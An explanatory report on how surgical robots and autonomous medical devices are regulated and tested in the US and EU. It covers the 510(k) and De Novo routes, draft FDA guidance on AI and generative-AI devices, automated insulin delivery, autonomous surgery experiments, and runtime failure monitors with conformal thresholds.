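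A 510(k) application for a surgical robot may contain no patient data. A 2023 clearance for the da Vinci SP, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, covered a new way for surgeons to adjust the depth of the point around which an instrument arm pivots. The evidence consisted of software tests, an evaluation with users and tests of how long parts last. Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* describes a clearance, based on bench tests alone, for redesigned instruments that measure force at the tip and let the surgeon feel it through the hand controls.

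The De Novo route is for devices with no suitable predicate. Ottava's maker used it because of the robot's moving table. When the FDA grants such a request, it creates a new category of device and a list of requirements called special controls, which later devices in the category must also meet. Ottava's list has 16 entries, including motion accuracy, electrical safety, software, user tests, clinical performance and a training programme. The maker may sell the robot only to hospitals that run this programme.

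Later robots can then use the 510(k) route. In December 2025, the FDA cleared Versius Plus, an updated robot, within the category it had created for the original. MIRA, a miniature robot that goes inside the abdomen, received De Novo authorisation in 2024 and, according to the FDA's records, 510(k) clearance in August 2026.

The FDA's clinical requirements differ even within the De Novo route. According to the order republished by Innolitics, the FDA required another study of the MIRA after it went on sale, one that included groups with few patients in the original study. The agency decided that Ottava's existing data made such a study unnecessary.

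### The dispute over similarity

Critics object that a 510(k) clearance shows only that a device resembles an older one, which may itself have had little clinical testing. Small declines in safety could also build up over several generations of devices. If each comparison could miss a 10% relative increase in complications, a complication rate of 2% could rise to 3.2% after five generations without any device failing its test.

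Similarity is a particularly poor guide when surgeons start using a robot for a different disease. The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) reminded patients and doctors that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or breast cancer treatment. In December 2025, the agency cleared the da Vinci SP for uses that included nipple-sparing mastectomy.

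The group Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety has asked the FDA to withdraw or amend that clearance. Its petition, *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (congress.wiki, 2026), asks for the procedure to be removed from the robot's approved uses until long-term cancer data are available. The group also wants the FDA to restore its earlier safety warnings. The petitioners have a point about the kind of evidence needed, because accurate movements and low complication rates after a month don't show whether cancer will return years later.

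Others think the FDA already asks too much. *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (Shapiro and Mullen, 2021) complains that the agency, which used to clear surgical robots as tools, now regulates them almost as if they were treatments responsible for long-term results. On this view, a robot that holds scissors should have to hold them accurately, and the surgeon is responsible for choosing the operation.

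For small changes, the 510(k) route is easy to defend. If a maker changes only how an instrument is cleaned and how often it can be reused, laboratory tests address the change directly, while a trial with 60 patients would probably detect nothing. The FDA can ask for clinical data when a difference makes them necessary. Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents* reports that in 2023 the agency proposed draft guidance on choosing predicates, on when to collect clinical data and on implants. The FDA's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, still included the guidance on clinical data.

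The argument that a surgical robot is only a tool is weaker when the robot changes the operation itself, for instance by letting surgeons remove tissue through a smaller opening. The surgeon may then perform the procedure perfectly and still leave cancer behind.

### The European route

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess surgical robots before they are sold. The maker prepares technical documents and an evaluation of the clinical evidence, and a notified body reviews them and audits the company. If the review succeeds, the maker can put the CE mark on the robot and sell it. The tests largely follow the same international standards as in the United States. Makers can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device, but the regulation that took effect in 2021 made this harder.

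The Versius received its CE mark in 2019, under the earlier rules and five years before its American authorisation. By October 2024, surgeons had used it in more than 26,000 operations, according to company figures reported in *CMR Surgical wins FDA nod for surgical robot Versius* (Deswal, 2024). This many operations can reveal problems that a study of 60 patients would miss, but only if hospitals record and report them.

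### The 2026 draft guidance

Until recently, makers had to infer much of what the FDA wanted from its earlier decisions. In September 2026, the agency published a 50-page draft guidance on applications for robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, an article from the insurer Medmarc, says this is apparently the agency's first formal guidance on the subject. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

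The draft sets out the laboratory and clinical evidence that an application should contain. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists its main topics:

- the stability of the system and its latency
- the movement and position of the instruments
- the surgeon's view of the operation
- software, wireless connections and cybersecurity
- sterilisation
- clinical data
- labelling and training

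Most of these correspond to tests that CMR had already run on the Versius, so the draft's main effect may be to make applications more consistent. Like other FDA guidance, it would be a recommendation, and a maker could justify a different approach.

The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. According to Medmarc, it excludes autonomous robots, robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, and some robotic catheters. The FDA says parts of the draft's advice may still be useful for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The agency held a separate workshop about these systems on 2 and 3 December 2026, announced in its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*.

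In a letter dated 23 November, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, asked the FDA to make the draft "more risk based and less prescriptive", in the words of Targeted News Service. The news service also reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association wants a more risk-based document with clearer expectations for cybersecurity and training. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with the agency's other guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation.

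A risk-based approach would match the amount of testing to the harm a device could cause, so a maker could skip tests that have little bearing on its robot. But the choice of tests would then depend more on the maker's own hazard analysis. Fixed tests make robots easier to compare, particularly if makers also publish their measurements.

Before simulated operations can replace some animal tests, the FDA will also have to decide how much evidence of the simulator's accuracy to require. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has put surgical robots on its list of guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

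### The place of formal proof

The FDA's orders for Versius, MIRA and Ottava all require "software verification, validation, and hazard analysis". Verification here means gathering evidence that software meets its written requirements, mostly through tests and reviews. None of the orders requires a mathematical proof, and the Versius summary doesn't list one. IEC 62304 doesn't require one either, even for class C software.

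The FDA has considered mathematical evidence for devices that adjust treatment automatically, for example in response to a patient's blood pressure. RAPS's account of a 2021 draft on these devices mentions a possible role for computational and mathematical methods alongside laboratory, animal and human tests. The FDA issued the final version in 2023 as *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. Computational models of this kind usually simulate patients, which is still a form of testing.

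A maker could still include a proof in an application. For the instrument approaching tissue, the hazard analysis could list the braking filter as a protective device, the software documents could contain the proof, and bench tests could supply the delay and braking limits used in the proof.

Aviation developers have a clearer reason to use formal proofs, because DO-333, a supplement to the industry's software standard, describes how they can replace some software tests with proofs. The FDA's orders for surgical robots have no similar provision, so a company that pays for a proof can't count on running fewer tests.

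## How learned and autonomous functions in medical devices are tested

The tests that CMR ran on the Versius would also suit a robot with a learned function, but they wouldn't show whether a neural network works on patients unlike those in its training data, or what a surgeon does when the network is wrong. If the function also acts by itself, the maker has to find out what happens when nobody intervenes.

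In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that deals with both gaps. The agency received 46 comments, and RAPS reports that the two main trade groups wanted the guidance to match the agency's other AI guidance. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor.

### Training data and test data

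Developers divide their data into three parts: training data to adjust the network's weights, tuning data to choose between designs and settings, and test data to measure the finished network. The draft guidance asks for test data that are independent of the other two parts. If developers use the test results to improve the network and then test it again on the same data, the test data have become tuning data and the new score is too high.

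A team can easily choose test data that isn't independent of its training data. Suppose it has 100,000 video frames from 50 gallbladder operations and wants a network to recognise the cystic duct, the tube that a surgeon must clip and cut. If the team sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing, almost every test frame will closely resemble a training frame from the same patient, and the network can score well by memorising patients. Setting aside ten whole operations avoids this. The test still has about 20,000 frames, but they come from only ten patients, so even a perfect result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with the network failing in up to 26% of patients.

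A stricter test uses data from hospitals that were excluded entirely from training. Each hospital has its own endoscopes, lighting and surgical habits, and a network may learn to depend on them. The network that misjudged the phase of the rabbit operations was applied to data that differed from its training data in this kind of way.

Someone also has to decide the correct answer for each test case. For images, this is usually a panel of specialists who label each case separately and then settle their disagreements. If the specialists disagree about 5% of the frames, a measured error rate of 3% depends as much on the labels as on the network.

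An average can hide poor results for some patients. If a network finds the duct in 97% of patients without scarring and 77% of those with it, and 10% of patients have scarring, the overall figure is 95%. The draft guidance therefore calls for separate results by patient group, such as age and sex, and by clinical site. Each group needs enough patients to give a precise result. In a group of 50 patients with a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a test could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

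Medical Device Network (2025) reports that makers evaluated many of the AI devices sold in the United States mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA noted that such tests aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing real-world conditions. Past data are at least the right kind of evidence for software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, because the mark doesn't alter the scan. A learned controller's actions, however, change what its camera records next, and in the rabbit study, scores on recordings predicted safety poorly.

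### Clinicians and software as a team

In a standalone test, the software and clinicians judge the same cases, and the device maker compares their error rates. In a reader study, clinicians judge each case once with the software and once without it, usually several weeks apart so that they forget their first answer. The reader study is more informative if a clinician will make the final decision, because accurate software can still have little effect on clinicians' decisions or make them worse.

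One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists scored mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

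Automation bias undermines the usual argument for supervision. Suppose a surgeon misses 10% of dangerous movements and a warning system misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.5%. But if the surgeon relies on the system and notices just one in five of the movements the system misses, both miss 4%. That is still less than the surgeon would miss alone, but eight times as much as if their mistakes were independent.

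Agler also lists the opposite problem, in which users distrust an autonomous function and reject it even when it is right. A user test can measure both problems if the testers plant errors in it. Without planted errors, if a function fails once in 1,000 uses, 16 surgical teams would probably see no failure, and the testers would learn only that the teams can use the function when it works correctly.

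Some errors happen too fast for any supervisor to stop. An instrument 2 mm from the tissue and moving toward it at 20 mm/s makes contact in 0.1 seconds, but people need about 0.2 seconds to react even to a signal they expect. Training can't close this gap, so the maker has to slow the robot down or add a safety filter, and then test whichever measure it chose.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, and many wear an autonomous device all day that adjusts the dose every few minutes using a glucose sensor under the skin. In control terms, the patient's body is the plant, the system being controlled. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

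Developers tested their control algorithms on simulated patients before human trials. The universities of Virginia and Padova built a model of how the body absorbs food, uses insulin and regulates glucose, and varied its parameters to create 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of these algorithms. Developers could test an algorithm on all 300 virtual patients by simulating large meals, missed meals and faulty sensor readings. Simulation results could justify a human trial, but the trial was still necessary because illness, exercise and forgetfulness are hard to model.

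Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, was the first commercial system that could both raise and lower the insulin dose automatically. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues reported the main trial, which had no comparison group. In it, 124 people used the system at home for about three months, and none had ketoacidosis or a severe episode of low blood sugar in 12,389 patient-days. That is 34 years of use, so by the rule of three the true rate of either event could still have been as high as about nine a year per 100 users.

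A later trial of a different system, Control-IQ, had a control group. Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to an ordinary pump and sensor for six months. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%. One person in the automated group had ketoacidosis because the pump failed, which no control algorithm could have prevented. The FDA had reviewed the 670G as a high-risk device, but it authorised Control-IQ through the De Novo route, which let later systems use the 510(k) route.

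Both systems still require the patient to tell the pump about meals, and both have a fallback mode. When the 670G detected that its sensor readings might be unreliable, it delivered insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and then returned control to the patient. This protected patients but annoyed them, and in ordinary use many turned the automatic mode off, partly because of its alarms and prompts.

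Neither system learned to control glucose by imitating people, so they are a precedent for testing autonomy rather than neural networks. They had advantages that a surgical robot lacks. Glucose is a single number that changes over minutes, the patient can usually correct a bad dose by eating or taking more insulin, and the patient can fall back on their previous treatment. A surgical robot may have only a fraction of a second to respond, and no simulator of bleeding, tearing tissue has comparable standing with the FDA.

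### Experiments in autonomous surgery

In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford reported in *Science Robotics* that SRT-H had carried out part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs, using a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. SRT-H had to clip and cut the cystic duct and the artery beside it. The researchers divided this task into 17 steps, such as gripping the gallbladder and placing the first clip.

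The system has two learned policies. The upper policy takes camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as moving an arm slightly to the left. The lower policy turns that instruction and the images into movements. The researchers trained the system on about 17 hours of demonstrations from 34 gallbladders. They also had people correct the robot as it worked so that the upper policy could learn when to issue corrections.

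In the final test, SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without help from the researchers. It took about five minutes per organ, longer than a surgeon takes, and corrected itself about six times on each. In other trials, it also worked when dyes made the tissue look bloody.

Eight successes in eight trials allow a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. Counting individual corrections instead of trials doesn't lower this limit. If the corrections were independent, about 48 successful ones would limit the failure rate of a single correction to 6%, which again comes to 31% over six corrections. The trials also used dead organs, which don't bleed or move with breathing and heartbeat.

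Researchers have also tested autonomous systems in live animals. In 2022, a robot called STAR stitched the intestines of four pigs. It relied mainly on planning software, and a person approved its plans. The 2026 rabbit operations went further in one respect, because a learned policy controlled both robot arms.

In July 2026, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (ABC News, 2026) reported some of the year's best-known results, operations on live pigs by humanoid robots. Surgeons controlled the robots during the gallbladder removals (Cockerill, *World First*, 2026). The operations show that a general-purpose body can hold surgical instruments steadily enough, which is a matter for bench tests, but they are not evidence about whether software could choose the movements.

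### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is harder to test than a network that recognises a duct. Makers of ordinary software can check its outputs on a representative sample of inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's concern that this may not work for generative AI, because no practical sample could cover everything that users might enter and the software might produce.

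By autumn 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI but none that use generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. In August, the agency asked for comments on how it might assess generative AI devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with no legal force, and the agency says it is not draft guidance.

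The paper places each function on a grid according to how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The examples below come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

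| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs an action | Suggests a cream for poison ivy | Tells a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A manufacturer can't lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its output. The FDA would also count errors of both too much and too little caution, so software that sent everyone to hospital would fail.

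The FDA models its tests on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the finished device through benchmarks, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens to board exams. The benchmarks would cover ten topics, and a maker would choose those relevant to its device. They include recognising an emergency, staying within the intended use when a user tries to push the device beyond it, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when the same question is worded differently. Another topic, for devices that act in several steps, covers whether the device notices errors in its tools and asks a person before doing something irreversible.

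Judges independent of the maker should assess the device's answers, and they could include a language model. Where no single answer is right, the paper suggests comparing the device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician's answers.

Clinical confirmation would then use one or more of five methods. The FDA wrote the paper with software in mind, and most of the methods would show less about a surgical robot, as the last column suggests.

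| Method | What happens | Weakness for a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes records of real patients | Its movements can't affect what it sees next |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but nobody acts on its output | The surgeon's movements, not its own, determine each new image |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | An actor can't stand in for tissue |
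| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | A bad movement may look harmless until the next one |
| Prospective study | Patients receive care that uses the device | Rare injuries may not occur |

Shadow deployment would still be useful for a robot's perception. A network that labels the cystic duct could run silently during hundreds of operations, and surgeons could check its labels afterwards without risk to patients. For a policy like SRT-H, shadow deployment would show only what the policy would have done from positions a surgeon reached.

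It is also unclear whether the paper covers vision-language-action models, because the FDA defines generative AI as models that create synthetic content such as text, images and video, and doesn't mention motor commands. But these models come from the same family of networks as generative AI and also have too many possible inputs to test, so the argument for a new kind of test applies to them too.

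RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. Without such criteria, it argues, makers could describe similar devices differently, and small differences in wording could lead to very different requirements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device.

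The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather have makers show how well a device does each task it is sold for. This objection is sound, since exams work for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually handle easy ones, and neural networks often fail where no person would. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that benchmarking and confirmation are mostly new names for tests that makers already run. Lenz considers it a more basic question how a maker should write requirements for a device whose output varies, since those requirements determine what counts as a pass.

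### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, which is paid to help manufacturers obtain clearance, has argued since 2024 for exchanging studies before sale for monitoring afterwards. It says that a study before sale captures one version of the software on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it argues, continues through every later version and can find failures that nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist quoted by MedTech Dive, also welcomes the attention to monitoring, but because she thinks current standards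 are too loose and vendors don't always keep their products working well.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that freedom. A pilot programme, TEMPO, goes some way in this direction. According to MedTech Dive, it lets companies collect data from real use before they have authorisation, and one participant provides talking therapy by phone using an AI voice.

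Accepting less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes more sense for some devices than for others. If software drafts radiology reports and a radiologist corrects them, monitoring can catch a fault before it does much harm. A surgical robot's mistakes are often irreversible. Suppose a robot seriously injures one patient in 50 but, by luck, none of the 60 in its first study. If monitoring detects the problem after 500 further operations, the robot will have injured about ten people. The maker could reduce that number by starting in a few hospitals, with a surgeon ready to take over, but this is close to running a clinical trial.

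More monitoring also means more work for whoever is responsible for it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

The FDA's legal power is also uncertain, and the paper deliberately leaves the subject out. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. *Medical robotics* (Yang, 2017) had already raised the problem for surgical robots, observing that a robot at the highest levels of autonomy would be practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate.

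Covington warns that formal policy could take years, because the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came long after its first discussion paper in 2019. The agency now seems to want to move faster. The priorities Taylor describes include draft guidance on generative AI within 12 months.

### The workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA's workshop of 2 and 3 December 2026 covered robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon controls from a distance. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited makers, clinicians and patients to describe their experiences, to help it weigh benefits against risks. Federal pages like this one now often use "SI" for the same technology as "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

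Agler had set out the agency's thinking in August. The expected benefits include more consistent work, less fatigue for surgeons, and care in places without specialists. The risks include automation bias and errors that happen too quickly to interrupt, both of which make supervision unreliable. Agler suggests addressing these risks with bench, animal and clinical studies, tests with users, and validation of the algorithm, but doesn't propose a new kind of test for autonomy. Agler also warns makers that adding autonomy can move a device from class II to the premarket approval route.

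The maker of a remotely operated surgical robot has to test at least one autonomous function, even if the surgeon is meant to make every decision. If the connection fails, the robot has to hold still, withdraw or carry on by itself until someone in the room can take over. Even when the connection works, if a signal takes 0.2 seconds to travel to the surgeon and back, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s covers 4 mm before any correction arrives.

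## Detecting failure while the robot is working

Some of a surgical robot's failures will first occur during use, and a runtime monitor is meant to detect them as they happen. It computes a score from the robot's data several times a second and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The data may be sensor readings, the activity inside the policy's network, the policy's next planned movements, or video showing the task's progress.

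After an alarm, the robot may slow down, stop, switch to a verified backup controller, retry the step or call a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify in advance the response to each condition, its deadline and the person responsible for resolving the problem. The deadline can be short. For example, an instrument that needs 2.7 mm to stop will still reach the tissue if the alarm comes when it is 2 mm away.

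### Checking rules on live signals

The simplest monitors check a temporal-logic rule while the robot is running. For the instrument, the monitor can compute the gap that would remain after braking, allowing for the arm's delay (d − 0.085v − v²/400), and raise an alarm when this gap falls below, say, 0.5 mm. At 20 mm/s, the alarm is triggered 3.2 mm from the tissue.

The monitor also needs a forecast to detect early that the robot will break a rule about progress. The instrument has to come within 2 mm of the tissue within ten seconds, so it can't break this rule until the ten seconds are up. But if it is still 30 mm away with one second left, it needs another 1.4 seconds even at top speed, so the monitor can already report a failure.

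These monitors need little computation, and engineers can verify their code. However, they detect only failures that someone has described in a rule about quantities the robot can measure. It is hard to write a formula for recognizing a badly gripped needle in a camera image, so researchers train monitors to detect failures of that kind.

### Inconsistent plans and unfamiliar inputs

Many policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that samples many possible plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. If most plans pass a vessel on the left and a moment later most pass it on the right, the difference is large. Sentinel adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when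 the total is unusually high.

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by steadily moving an object to the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check from video whether the task is progressing. Agia and colleagues tested both parts on a real robot pushing a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs. The comparison of plans detected eight failures and the video check detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. The video model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow for an urgent problem.

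Sampling many plans is slow too. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sentinel took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, while the best version of the paper's own monitor, FAIL-Detect, took at most 0.04 seconds. That version scores how unfamiliar the robot's inputs are. A network learns to convert camera and joint data from successful runs into numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0. Unfamiliar data tend to produce numbers far from 0, so the monitor uses the squared distance from 0 as the score.

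FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure. With the best scoring method for each test, its balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failed runs that set off an alarm and the percentage of successful runs that don't, so guessing scores 50%.

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. In one of Sentinel's simulated tests, the policy closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of attempts, and three monitors that measured how unusual the scene looked raised a false alarm in every successful run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are also unusually uncertain, so it can miss a failure that shows only one of these signs.

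### Learning from past failures

Developers can train a classifier to recognise failures if they have recordings of them. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the activity in the last layer of a vision-language-action model and adds less than a millisecond to each step. Its developers trained it on successful and failed runs, then tested it on new tasks. In simulation, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

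Long tasks are harder to monitor because the same scene can be right at one stage and wrong at another. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on predictions of what the robot's camera should record after each planned movement. On simulated household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps, its balanced accuracy was 78%, against 64% for the best alternative. They reported each monitor's accuracy at the threshold that worked best in these tests, so accuracy in use could be lower.

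Recordings of human errors in surgery already exist. In *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026) used human-labelled examples to train a classifier to detect errors that surgeons make when suturing and passing needles with a robot. The classifier combines video, instrument motion and written descriptions of typical errors. But a robot controlled by a learned policy may make mistakes that no surgeon makes, and a classifier trained on surgeons' errors could miss them.

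General vision-language models need no such training, but they are unreliable at judging whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 finished attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. On assembly tasks where success depended on physical contact, none exceeded 60%. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm. Newer models may do better, but surgery depends on the kind of contact that these models judged least accurately.

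### Twenty kinds of failure in surgical tasks

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for learned policies on the research version of the da Vinci. A network trained on successful demonstrations predicts how the camera image should change over the next few frames, given the recent images and the commanded movements. The monitor's score measures how far the real image departs from that prediction.

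The researchers tested their monitor on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two real ones (pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt). The test had 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with 20 kinds of failure, such as a dropped needle or blood on the lens. The researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately. The table compares their monitor with others that they adapted to the same runs. The camera-based results are for a camera at the robot's wrist.

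| What the monitor measures | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the expected change in the image (their monitor) | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar images and joint data (FAIL-Detect's best score) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Variety among one policy's sampled actions | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| A vision-language model's verdict on the video | 17.8% | 16.2% |

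The monitors based on disagreement or variety missed most failures because a policy can issue steady commands while the needle slips. The best monitor's detection rate depended on its view of the instrument. It detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera further away. Using the wrist camera, it detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers caused but 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because two false alarms in 80 runs are consistent with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 9%.

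On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was only 0.07 seconds when the robot lost its grip on the tissue, but 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The monitor therefore detects failures but does not predict them. An instrument moving at 20 mm/s would travel about 20 mm during the average delay, so the robot would still need a braking filter to prevent a collision.

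### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that limits false alarms to a stated rate α. Engineers record N successful runs, take the highest score from each, and sort these peaks from smallest to largest as s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎ and so on. The threshold λ is

λ = s₍ₖ₎, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

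For example, suppose nine successful runs had peaks of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.8, and engineers accept false alarms in 20% of successful runs. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest value, 4.2. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the top two places, and so exceeds 4.2, is 2 in 10.

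The formula guarantees that a new successful run has a probability of at most α of raising an alarm at any point, provided the runs are exchangeable, which means that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. It makes no other assumption about how the scores are distributed, and it works even if the score is a poor one. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches, because the calculation uses no failed runs, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

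The number of successful runs limits how low the false-alarm rate α can be set. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs per task, so their threshold for α = 5% was the highest of the 19 peaks. They could not have set a lower rate with 19 runs, and a 1% rate needs at least 99. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs they might have recorded, and about 14% of those sets would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

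Some monitors leave out the "+ 1" in the formula. With 20 runs and α = 5%, they would use the 19th peak instead of the 20th, and the false-alarm rate could be 2 in 21, or nearly 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected threshold like this, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Foresight vary the threshold during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be a sign of failure while it waits. These thresholds follow a schedule fixed during calibration and don't adjust to new conditions, although Zhang and colleagues call them adaptive.

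### When conditions change

If smoke in the patient added 1.5 to every score in the example, six of the nine calibration runs would exceed 4.2 although all of them succeeded, so the false-alarm rate would be about 67% instead of 20%. A change that lowered the scores would be harder to notice, because the monitor would raise fewer alarms and miss more failures.

Xu and colleagues saw this happen on real robots. They set thresholds with towels like those in the training data, then gave the robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Most of their scoring methods became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other changes that can invalidate the guarantee, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators. Updating the policy can also invalidate it, because it changes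 the runs the monitor scores.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the guarantee held fell by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks but gave little indication of which ones would have large drops.

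One remedy is to calibrate on more varied runs. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In tests on a real arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting, the extra runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. But more than half the test runs failed, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second. The researchers also say their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

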